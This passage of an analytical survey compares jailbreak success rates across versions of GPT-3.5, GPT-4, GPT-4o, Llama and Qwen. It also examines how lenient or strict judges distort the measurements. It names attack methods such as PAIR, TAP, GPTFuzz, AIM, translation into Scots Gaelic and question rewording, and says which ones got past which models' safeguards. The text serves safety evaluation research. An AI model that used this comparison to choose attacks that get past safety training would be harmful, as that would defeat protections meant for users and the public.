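The figure of 51.3% looks hard to square with the 10.3% that Shen and colleagues measured on the same snapshot. Most of the gap probably comes from the way Takemoto counted. He tried 24 hand-written prompts on each question and recorded a success if any of them got an answer. If each try had succeeded independently 10.3% of the time, 24 tries would have produced at least one success for about 93% of the questions. The real figure was much lower because the successes were concentrated on certain topics, as his results for the November snapshot show:

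| Type of question | Asked plainly | Hand-written prompts | PAIR | Freshly reworded questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 0.0% | 6.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Illegal activity | 0.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Privacy violation | 13.3% | 16.7% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Health advice | 43.3% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Legal opinion | 86.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
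| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **All 13 types** | **34.4%** | **51.3%** | **72.8%** | **81.0%** |

By November the old templates worked mainly on questions that the model was fairly likely to answer anyway. On fraud, 24 templates together got answers to 2 questions out of 30, while fresh rewording got answers to 20. Health advice is the exception, and Takemoto suggests that his method tones down disturbing language, which a question about managing a bowel disease doesn't contain.

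He also tried a separate set of 50 requests for harmful behaviour. On the November snapshot, the hand-written prompts succeeded for 8% of these requests, PAIR for 54% and fresh rewording for 80%. The 51.3% in the main test therefore overstates how useful the old templates were to someone with seriously harmful questions.

Takemoto's 72.8% for PAIR is close to the 71% that *JailbreakBench* measured on the same snapshot, although the questions and judges differed.

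Comparing the rates in Takemoto's study with those of Shen and colleagues is risky because the two studies used different judges. Takemoto's November baseline was lower (34.4% versus 41.6%), even though he gave the model 25 chances to answer each plain question, which can only raise the rate. Each study used one judge for all three snapshots, so the trend within each is more reliable.

The steady 80% is harder to interpret because the target also writes the attack in Takemoto's method, so each new snapshot changes both the defender and the attacker. The November snapshot might have become both harder to fool and better at rewording questions. The choice of model that does the rewording matters. When Google's Gemini-Pro reworded the questions for attacks on GPT-3.5, the success rate was 65.1% instead of 81.0%. Using the same outside model to write the attacks on all three snapshots would have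 separated the two effects. Repeated rewording can also drift away from the original question. Takemoto reduced this problem by having the judge compare each reply with the original question rather than the milder version.

### Blocked wording and blocked methods

Takemoto also tested self-reminder, a defence whose workings are public. It surrounds the user's message with instructions for the model to behave responsibly. On the November snapshot, it cut the success rate of hand-written prompts from 51.3% to 35.9%, but that of freshly reworded questions only from 81.0% to 75.4% and that of PAIR only from 72.8% to 67.2%. OpenAI's November patch had a similarly uneven effect. Self-reminder contains no list of known jailbreaks, so a defence can affect the old templates most even if nobody designed it to target them. Takemoto thinks the distinctive set-up of these templates makes it easier for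 the reminder to take effect.

Together, the two studies suggest that the fall from 67.1% to 10.3% came from OpenAI blocking a particular style of prompt. Takemoto's results count strongly against the other possibility, that OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 reluctant to answer forbidden questions however they were asked, because the same snapshot still answered most of the same questions when they were reworded. The paraphrases show that even the block on the old prompts depended partly on their wording, since the same tricks worked more often with a few words misspelt.

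Unlike DAN and AIM, Takemoto's attack uses no role-play, so its success doesn't show whether role-play still worked in November. The closest evidence is the paraphrased templates, whose average ASR never exceeded 38.8%, compared with 67.1% for the originals in June. That gap might reflect real resistance to role-play, or the paraphrasing might have damaged the prompts. Shen and colleagues report no results for the paraphrased prompts on the June snapshot, where any damage would have been visible because the originals still worked.

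## Repeated tests in 2024 and the versions that lost ground

The studies of GPT-3.5 described so far stop at the November 2023 snapshot, on which most of the old templates failed. Two overlapping teams, with several members at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, kept testing as newer versions came out. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated a set of attacks every two weeks for *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, whose benchmark is now called JailbreakRadar. Liu and colleagues compared 33 versions of the GPT, Llama and Qwen models in *Robustness Over Time*, which appeared in a journal in March 2026.

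The two studies share three authors, a set of 160 forbidden questions and a judge, so they confirm each other less strongly than two unrelated studies would. The judge is GPT-4, given three labelled examples. Chu and colleagues report that it matched human labels on 94.84% of 640 replies, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that other judges agree with people more closely.

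### Attacks with and without old templates

Both studies used the automated attacks PAIR, TAP and GPTfuzz. All three need only the target's replies, so they also work on commercial models.

GPTFuzz rewrites templates that people wrote, so its prompts derive from the old jailbreaks. In PAIR and TAP, an attacker model writes fairly short prompts from scratch. This difference greatly affects how well some defences work. Chu and colleagues tested Prompt-Guard, a small filter from Meta that looks for jailbreak prompts. Averaged over eight models, it cut GPTFuzz's attack success rate (ASR) from 55% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 61% to 53% and TAP's from 64% to 59%.

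### A test every two weeks

For their repeated test, Chu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the aliases gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. They used the three automated methods, popular templates such as AIM, and attacks that disguise the question by encoding or translating it.

Every attack except PAIR began to succeed less often on GPT-3.5 around 16 February 2024, when OpenAI moved the alias from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. The human-written templates and most of the disguises largely stopped working. Chu and colleagues also describe GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP as relatively stable, which is consistent with these declines if GPTFuzz and TAP fell only a little. They present the results as curves, so the size of each drop is hard to state exactly.

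In the benchmark's main results, AIM worked for 99% of the questions on GPT-3.5, which is listed only as gpt-3.5-turbo, an alias without a date. That rate fits the June snapshot, on which Chen, Zaharia and Zou had found AIM getting answers to 96 questions out of 100, but not the January snapshot, on which the repeated test found such templates mostly blocked. The result therefore probably comes from before the switch, and anyone repeating the test through the same alias a few weeks later would have got a very different one.

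GPT-4 was much steadier, with only minor declines for Base64 encoding and for one "developer mode" template, as one would expect given that its alias pointed to the June 2023 snapshot the whole time. GPT-4 also serves as a control for the GPT-3.5 result. If the judge or the attack software had changed in mid-February, GPT-4's results should have changed too.

Chu and colleagues suspect that minor updates by OpenAI caused the small declines on GPT-4 and similar fluctuations on GPT-3.5 after February. Chance could also explain these changes. The team judged one reply per question, so eight more or fewer successful attacks out of 160 questions would shift an ASR by five percentage points.

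GPT-3.5's resistance to the templates dropped mainly in one step, when the snapshot changed, rather than gradually over the weeks. The earlier comparisons of two or three snapshots couldn't show this timing.

GPTFuzz kept working, which suggests that OpenAI didn't simply put a filter like Prompt-Guard in front of the model. Such a filter should have stopped GPTFuzz along with the templates it starts from. The description of the test doesn't state whether the team regenerated the automated attacks every two weeks or replayed the prompts from the first round, so the stable results could mean that the old prompts still worked or that the methods kept finding new ones.

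### One week in Gemini's web version

Google's Gemini may have changed in the same month. In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that splits a harmful question into milder ones and asks them over successive turns. With questions split by hand, GPT-4 as judge rated 81% of the conversations with Gemini Pro as harmful, the highest share among the five models they tested.

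The team got these preliminary results before 15 February 2024. When they went to Gemini's web version on 21 February to collect examples, it blocked some cases that had worked through the API on 14 February. It also refused harmless requests, such as describing something in a romantic light. Zhou and colleagues think Google's staff had noticed the problem and responded.

That may be right, but the comparison involves two services as well as two dates. Zhou and colleagues noticed that Claude's web version also seemed better than its API at preventing harmful answers, so Gemini's web version might have been stricter all along. They also don't say how many cases were blocked, so this is only anecdotal evidence of a patch.

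### The GPT-3.5 snapshot that alias users skipped

The test by Chu and colleagues followed the alias, which never pointed to the November 2023 snapshot. Liu and colleagues tested that snapshot by name, along with those before and after it. They ran each test three times at temperature 0 and reported how often the model refused. By "refused" they in effect mean that the judge found no answer to the question, so the ASR is 100% minus the refusal rate:

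| Refusal rate of GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked plainly | 71.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| GPTFuzz | 14.4% | 56.2% | 25.0% |
| PAIR | 25.0% | 36.3% | 23.1% |
| TAP | 28.7% | 38.7% | 28.7% |

The November snapshot resisted all three attacks better than the June one, but the January snapshot lost three-quarters of that gain under GPTFuzz and all of it under PAIR and TAP. GPTFuzz's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 43.8% in November to 75.0% in January.

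Of 160 questions, the January snapshot answered about 50 more than the November one under GPTFuzz, 21 more under PAIR and 16 more under TAP. The GPTFuzz change is far too large to be chance. The TAP change alone might be chance, but it would be a coincidence for all three methods to shift in the same direction.

Most programmers had no reason to notice, because the alias moved them directly from the June snapshot to the January one. To them, the new version looked like an improvement. The refusal rate rose by 26 percentage points on plain questions and by about 11 points under GPTFuzz, and it hardly changed under PAIR and TAP. The repeated test also showed that the old templates had mostly stopped working.

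A programmer who had chosen the November snapshot by name and then moved to the January one got a model that was easier to jailbreak with all three methods. The January release was an improvement or a regression depending on which version the user was coming from. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* listed lower prices, more accurate output in requested formats and a fix for a text-encoding bug, but did not mention the change in resistance to jailbreaks.

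The evidence for this regression comes from regenerated attacks in a single study. Shen and colleagues replayed their large archive of templates only up to November, and Chu and colleagues' test did not include the November snapshot. So it's unclear how many of the archived prompts that OpenAI blocked in November worked again in January. The human-written templates did much worse in January than in June, but they might still have done better than in November.

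Liu and colleagues spotted the change of alias through weekly tests, but those tests don't help here because they covered only misclassification. The team didn't have time to run every attack each week, so it left out the jailbreaks.

### When a safer model has a worse drop rate

Besides the two refusal rates, Liu and colleagues calculate a "performance drop rate", which measures how much of a model's caution disappears under attack:

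drop rate = (refusal rate when asked plainly − refusal rate under attack) / refusal rate when asked plainly

A model can raise its drop rate simply by refusing more plain questions, even though a lower drop rate is supposed to be better. This happened with the small versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen1.5 refused 25.0% of plain questions and 16.2% under PAIR, so its drop rate was (25.0 − 16.2) / 25.0, or about 35%. Qwen3 refused 90.6% of plain questions and 18.1% under PAIR, so its drop rate was (90.6 − 18.1) / 90.6, or 80%.

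Qwen3 answered fewer forbidden questions, both when asked directly and after PAIR reworded them, yet its drop rate was more than twice as high. Liu and colleagues point out this effect themselves. The drop rate shows that almost all of Qwen3's extra refusals disappeared with the reworded questions, but it doesn't measure how easy a model is to jailbreak.

The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 had the best drop rate in the GPT table, −16%, because it refused 53.7% of plain questions and 62.5% under TAP. But it still refused less often under TAP than any of the three later GPT-4 versions. TAP seems to have backfired on some questions, perhaps because the rewriting made mild questions look suspicious or drifted so far from the original that the reply no longer answered it.

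The drop rates are also hard to trust because the refusal rates for plain questions look too high. Liu and colleagues report that the November snapshot of GPT-3.5 refused every plain question, but Shen and colleagues found that it answered 41.6% of theirs, and Takemoto found 34.4%. Those two studies used different questions. Chu and colleagues used the same set as Liu and colleagues, and they measured a baseline rate of 31% on the small chat version of Llama 2, where Liu and colleagues report 0%. That gap can't be chance, and neither team explains it.

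The results under attack also differ between the two studies. Liu and colleagues measured an ASR of 50% for PAIR on GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, while Chu and colleagues measured 80% through the alias that pointed to it. For GPTFuzz, Liu and colleagues measured 79% and Chu and colleagues measured 41%. Automated attacks depend on settings such as the number of rewrites and the choice of attacker model, so it only makes sense to compare versions within one study, and even there small differences probably mean little.

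### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and its successors include two much larger losses than anything in the GPT-3.5 table. These are again refusal rates, so higher is safer:

| Version | Asked plainly | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
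| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

GPT-4 grew steadily more resistant until January 2024, but the April version of GPT-4 Turbo lost most of its resistance to GPTFuzz, whose attack success rate rose from 46.3% to 86.3%. The rate at which the model answered plain questions also rose, but only by about 16 percentage points. Under PAIR and TAP, the April version did only slightly worse than the January version. The weakness therefore seems specific to prompts derived from human-written templates.

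GPT-4o, released the next month, reversed the pattern. Resistance to GPTFuzz improved a little, while the ASR of PAIR rose from 36.6% to 89.4% and that of TAP from 28.1% to 78.7%. Liu and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a separate family and correctly describe it as improving with each version, but even its November 2024 version resisted PAIR and TAP much less than the original GPT-4 from June 2023 did.

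Part of this drop may come from differences in the attack. GPT-4o is newer than the other models, and if the team tested it later with a stronger attacker model or more attempts, it would look weaker than it was. Testing GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in the same month with the same attacker would settle this.

If the figures are right, which update looks like the regression depends on the attack method used. A team that tested only with PAIR would have seen little change in April and a severe regression in May, while a team that tested only with GPTFuzz would have seen a severe regression in April and a slight recovery in May.

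Ordinary users could learn little from a version number about how well a model resisted jailbreaks. Requests for GPT-4 that didn't name a snapshot went to the June 2023 one, which refused less often than the two Turbo previews under all three attacks. The newest model in April 2024 was the weakest against GPTFuzz.

### Llama and Qwen

Meta and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their Llama and Qwen models, so researchers can download each version and run it themselves. This removes one of the main uncertainties in tests of commercial models, which is whether the company has added a filter or changed the model without changing its name.

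The table compares the oldest and newest versions that developers had trained to act as assistants, at roughly equal sizes. (The number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters.)

| Version | Asked plainly | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, 7B | 100% | 76.2% | 43.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 96.9% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 100% | 65.0% | 42.5% | 56.9% |
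| Llama 3, 70B | 91.2% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen1.5, 7B | 25.0% | 11.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 90.6% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen1.5, 32B | 63.1% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 86.3% | 10.6% | 15.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 72B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 91.9% | 23.8% | 14.9% | 20.6% |

The small Llama 3 did better than its predecessor against PAIR and TAP but worse against GPTFuzz. The large one did better against PAIR, worse against TAP and about the same against GPTFuzz. In their summary, Liu and colleagues call the Llama 3 family much worse than earlier versions on all tasks, but that seems too harsh for jailbreaks.

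Their conclusion also covers base models, which haven't been trained as assistants and so never learned to refuse. The base version of the small Llama 2 scored a "refusal" rate of 88.8% under PAIR, about twice the 43.1% of the version with safety training. The base model probably rambled or continued the text in some useless way, and the judge correctly found no answer. Safety training is unlikely to have halved the model's resistance. The base version of the small Llama 3 scored only 35.0%, which may just mean that it was better at answering questions.

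The Qwen results show that refusals of plain questions can reveal little about resistance to jailbreaks. At the smallest size, refusals of plain forbidden questions rose from 25.0% to 90.6% between Qwen1.5 and Qwen3, while refusals under each of the three attacks, including PAIR, rose by about two percentage points or less. Testing only the plain questions would have suggested that the model had become far safer.

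Among the largest Qwen models, Qwen2.5 refused over four times as many plain questions as Qwen1.5. It also better resisted GPTFuzz, which reworks templates, but was easier to break with PAIR and TAP, which write prompts from scratch. The refusal rate fell from 34.8% to 14.9% under PAIR and from 35.6% to 20.6% under TAP.

### Does resistance to jailbreaks cost accuracy?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between jailbreak resistance and performance on other tasks could explain why a company would release a model that is easier to jailbreak than the last one. They had GPT-3.5 label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It scored 87.4% in June 2023, 18.9% in November and 74.2% in January 2024. The November version was also the best at resisting jailbreaks, and they suspect that its new safety systems caused both the resistance and the low score.

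Their documentary evidence for these systems is thin. It comes from OpenAI's announcement of "GPTs", the custom chatbots that users can build from ChatGPT. The systems in that announcement may check what users build and may not be part of the November snapshot.

To test the idea, they took the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples designed to make models safer:

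| Qwen2, 7B | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal rate, asked plainly | 31.2% | 81.2% |
| Refusal rate, GPTFuzz | 13.7% | 43.8% |
| Refusal rate, PAIR | 16.9% | 86.3% |
| Refusal rate, TAP | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy, sentiment (SST-2) | 83.8% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy, duplicate questions (QQP) | 52.4% | 38.2% |
| Accuracy, inference (MNLI) | 57.7% | 38.3% |
| Accuracy, inference (RTE) | 1.9% | 17.2% |
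| Accuracy, inference (QNLI) | 5.3% | 16.8% |

This one round of fine-tuning raised the small model's refusal rate under PAIR from 16.9% to 86.3%, while Alibaba's own updates from Qwen1.5 to Qwen3 had barely changed it. A model of this size evidently doesn't have to be weak to PAIR and TAP. GPTFuzz still succeeded more than half the time after the fine-tuning.

Accuracy on the sentiment test fell to 52.2%, about what one would get by tossing a coin. This supports the idea that safety training can make a model harder to jailbreak and worse at an unrelated task. But accuracy rose on two of the five tests. (Liu and colleagues' text lists QNLI among the tests that got worse, but in their table it improved and MNLI fell.)

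The scores before fine-tuning also raise doubts about what these tests measure. RTE and QNLI questions have two possible answers, so random guessing should get about half of them right. Poor inference alone can't explain a score of 1.9%, so the model must usually be giving its answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. The same applies to the 18.9% that GPT-3.5's November version scored on the sentiment test, and Liu and colleagues found that this version often ignored the required answer format. At least some of the drop in measured accuracy probably comes from a change in how the models phrase their answers, much as formatting marks had made GPT-4's code seem worse in 2023.

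This suggests another explanation for the January snapshot. OpenAI listed greater accuracy in producing requested formats among its improvements, and that alone could account for much of the recovery from 18.9% to 74.2%, even if OpenAI relaxed no safety measure. A model that follows formatting instructions more closely might also follow a jailbreak's instructions more closely, although nobody has tested this on the two snapshots.

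The fine-tuning experiment isn't enough to choose between these explanations. It shows that one kind of safety training had both effects on one small open model, but OpenAI may have used quite different methods on GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues also didn't fine-tune a second copy of Qwen2 on 20,000 examples unrelated to safety as a control, so it's unclear whether the sentiment score fell because of the safety content or because any fine-tuning of that kind would have lowered it.

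The trade-off between safety and accuracy also fails to explain the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which lost some of both. It refused less often than the January version under every attack, and it was the worst of the four GPT-4 versions on most of the classification tests. On MNLI, with three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 68.5%, compared with 85.9% for the January version.

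## Re-scoring old attacks with stricter judges

Every success rate in the 2024 tests depends on whether GPT-4, used as a judge with a short prompt, classified a reply as answering the question. But a reply can open cheerfully, follow the requested format and still contain nothing useful. If one judge counted such replies as successes when an attack was new, and a stricter judge rejects them on a later model, the attack will seem to have stopped working even though nobody patched it.

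### The Scots Gaelic jailbreak

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated each question into Scots Gaelic. They printed only the start of one example reply, in which GPT-4 seemed to begin giving instructions for a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues repeated the request in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and printed the full replies. These opened much like the published one, but the rest was empty advice to plan, gather materials, build and test.

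A patch probably doesn't explain this, since the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 gave similar results. The translation got past the refusal, but the answer was useless. Souly and colleagues print replies to only one request, so it's unclear how much of the 43% was equally useless.

They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that scores how useful a reply is. A language model (GPT-4o mini in their tests) reads the forbidden question and the reply. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

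score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply rated 3 for how specific it is and 5 for how convincing it is gets (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75. A refusal gets 0 whatever its ratings, and so does a non-refusal with the lowest rating on both. Under the instructions, a reply with no relevant content also counts as a refusal, because otherwise a good answer to the wrong question could score highly.

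To check the judge, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks, and took the median rating for each reply. Several automatic judges then scored the same replies:

| Judge | Average error | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Judge from the PAIR paper | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
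| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

A positive average error means the judge's scores were too high. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Word matching, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, did badly on both measures. It tended to give its highest ratings to jailbreaks that people rated low, so subtracting a fixed amount from old word-matching results wouldn't correct them.

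Souly and colleagues then ran 37 jailbreak methods with 313 questions on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The scores were usually well below those reported in the papers that introduced the methods. On GPT-4o, only two methods averaged above 0.5, and the best averaged 0.74.

This is weaker evidence about judging than the human ratings are, because several other things had changed too. The team chose questions that leading models refuse when asked plainly, and some of the models were newer than those in the original papers. An average score also differs from an attack success rate (ASR). If every reply were half useful, the average would be 0.5, while a yes-or-no judge might report 100% or 0%.

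The models were still vulnerable despite the low averages. An attacker who used the best of the methods for each question would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models.

Comparisons between models scored by this one judge are easier to interpret. Two versions of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of near-gibberish to the question, worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Souly and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against such strings.

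They also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse requests. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on 171 ordinary exam questions.

A strict score therefore reflects both a model's willingness to answer and its ability to do so. If a new version refuses an encoded question as often as the old one but decodes it better, its StrongREJECT score will rise, and this will look like a regression in safety training. This matters for the developers who now publish StrongREJECT scores with new models.

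### A complete answer to the original question

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if the reply shows an understanding of the harmful intent and answers the original question completely. They applied 11 attacks to 60 questions and sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini. After discarding replies that contained refusal phrases, they labelled 330 of the rest by hand. On a sample of 100, three people agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.86).

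Only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, a count derived from the published accuracy figures. More than three-quarters of the replies that didn't refuse still failed to answer the question.

JailMeter is the automatic judge they built to apply this criterion. It splits a reply into pieces, selects those related to the original question, and revises the selection for relevance and brevity. It then judges only what is left. This removes most of the stories, code and disclaimers that a jailbreak causes a model to produce, because such material can mislead a judge that reads the whole reply.

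The team compared it with judges from earlier studies. Precision is the share of replies a judge called successes that really were, and recall is the share of real successes that it caught:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% |
| JailMeter, small version | 95.15% | 88.00% | 90.41% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.30% | 53.45% | 84.93% |
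| StrongREJECT | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% |
| Judge of Shen and colleagues | 70.59% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge that marked every attack as a failure would score 77.88%. StrongREJECT scored only slightly higher, at 80.89%, and missed about three-quarters of the successful attacks. Its good results in 2024 don't necessarily contradict this, because the tests differed. Huang and colleagues removed the refusals, which are easy to judge, and required a yes or no, whereas the earlier raters could give partial marks.

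JailMeter also had an advantage because the same team wrote the criterion, labelled the replies and designed the judge. Its accuracy fell to 91.21% when they ran it on GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini.

### What a lenient judge does to levels and trends

The JailbreakRadar judge comes from Chu and colleagues' benchmark, and Liu and colleagues used the same judge prompt in *Robustness Over Time*. The judge marked 305 of the 330 replies as successes, of which 72 were real. Its ASR was 92%, while people found 22%. It marked 233 of the 257 failures (91%) as successes, so in practice it came close to measuring whether the model had refused.

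An ordinary test includes refusals, and the judge presumably gets most of those right, so its figures there should be less inflated. If it gets all of them right and otherwise makes the same errors as before, then:

reported ASR = 0.99 × share of useful replies + 0.91 × share of willing but useless replies

Three invented versions of a model show the effect:

| Invented version | Refuses | Willing but useless | Useful | Reported ASR |
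|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 76% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 58% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 10% | 55% |

An update from A to B would look like a clear improvement, but an attacker would get just as many useful answers. An update from C to B would quadruple the useful answers but raise the reported ASR by only two or three points.

The attack success rates (ASRs) in the 2024 studies may therefore greatly overstate how often models gave harmful answers, but a large change over time is still evidence of a change in refusals. GPTFuzz's ASR on GPT-3.5 rose sharply between the November 2023 and January 2024 snapshots, so the later snapshot almost certainly refused less. It is unknown how many of the extra replies were useful. The doubt is greater for PAIR and TAP because their rewritten prompts can drift away from the original question.

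However, the 23.61% precision does not apply directly to those studies. Chu and colleagues reported 94.84% agreement with human labels on their own 640 replies. The missing refusals alone can't explain that gap. If the judge got every refusal right and only 29% of the other replies, about 93% of the 640 would have to be refusals. The labellers may also have defined success differently, and the attacks differed.

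Huang and colleagues also used a different judging model, running the JailbreakRadar prompt on GPT-4o mini, while the 2024 studies used GPT-4. The choice of judging model can greatly affect the results. Shen and colleagues' judge detected none of the 73 successes when it ran on GPT-4o mini, but on its original model, ChatGLM, it had counted most jailbreak attempts on the early GPT-3.5 snapshots as successes. With GPT-5.1 as the judging model, StrongREJECT's precision and recall both dropped to zero.

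A researcher who upgrades the judge along with the model under test can therefore find a trend that comes only from the change of judge. Using several judges makes a result less dependent on any one of them, and one 2026 test of Claude models used a panel of five. It's simpler to save the old replies and score them again with the new judge, but few archives of jailbreak prompts include the replies.

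### Eleven attacks on twelve models

Huang and colleagues also used the small version of JailMeter to re-score the 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. On the 330 labelled replies, it had counted 75 successes and human labellers had counted 73, so it is much better suited than the JailbreakRadar judge to estimating success rates.

Overall, attack success rates were lower on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Several attacks also did much worse than in their original papers, particularly those that restate a question, break it into parts or rewrite it repeatedly. The models often replied willingly to these prompts without answering the original question.

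This supports the idea that developers have made real progress against published attacks, because fewer empty replies alone can't lower the success rate under this judge. It doesn't show that every attack became less successful on every new model. Each combination of attack and model was tested on 60 questions, so a measured rate near 50% could be off by about 13 percentage points.

A bigger limitation is that the team appears to have reused the same attack prompts, generated with the help of Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, on all 12 models. This makes the test closer to a replay, even for a method like PAIR, which normally adapts its prompts to the target model. Newer models may have resisted partly because the prompts weren't written for them.

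Model size can also distort the trend. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower ASRs than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated, multi-step jailbreaks and produced incoherent or off-topic replies. A larger model can follow the same instructions, so it gives a better answer once its safety training fails. If a small new model has a lower ASR than a large old one on these jailbreaks, it may just be less capable.

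Under word matching, the same weakness can make a small model look dangerous instead of safe. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), a study of jailbreaks on small models, found that they occasionally gave replies unrelated to the prompt, which word matching counted as successful attacks. The team switched to another model, Llama Guard 3, as the judge.

### From 96.0% to 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of judging eight attacks on three open models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. Each attack had 50 requests per model. Besides word matching, they used a classifier trained on human preferences and a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The averages over the three models are:

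| Attack | Word matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (evolving prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
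| **No jailbreak** | **12.7%** | **1.3%** | **8.0%** |

The translation attack ranked first under word matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. The team checked 50 of Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because Vicuna treated translation as the task. Word matching counts all 31 as successful attacks because they contain no refusal.

Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. The classifier counted far more successes for translation than the Qwen3 judge did, but it counted none for DeepInception, where the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150. This may be because the classifier handles fiction badly, or because the two judges use different criteria for harm.

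The Qwen3 judge isn't a gold standard either, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't check it against human labels. Qwen3 also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, which may have helped those attacks. The translation result doesn't depend on the judge alone, though, since anyone can see that a translated request isn't an answer.

Takemoto used the same rewriting method when he found steady success rates on three GPT-3.5 snapshots. His judge compared each reply with the original question, so it was probably more accurate than word matching. Still, the drop here from 88.0% to 22.7% is a good reason to re-score those replies before concluding that the snapshots were equally vulnerable.

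### More attempts and repeated runs

Even with the same judge, the number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. In the main test on Vicuna, rewriting had up to 25 replies per request and succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception had one reply and succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both at most five replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

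Published rates rarely match on all these points. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives the example of QueryAttack, reported at 82.2% on GPT-4 with AdvBench questions, and Past-Tense, reported at 88.0% on GPT-4o with JailbreakBench questions. Because both the models and the questions differ, nobody can tell from these rates which attack is better.

An attack's success also depends on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested variants of two kinds of attack on three models. The ASR of the best single variant was 18 to 33 percentage points below the coverage of all the variants together. If an archive keeps only one variant, its failure on a new model is weak evidence that the others would fail too.

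Repeating a request can produce successes even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times. With one reply per request, every judge had given a success rate of 0%. With 100 replies, the Qwen3 judge marked at least one as a success for half of the requests, and word matching did so for all of them.

Some of this could be judging error. A judge that wrongly accepted 0.7% of failed replies would report a success for about half of the requests after 100 tries at each, even if the model never gave a useful answer. One researcher's informal reading put the real figure at roughly 42%, which suggests that most of the successes were genuine.

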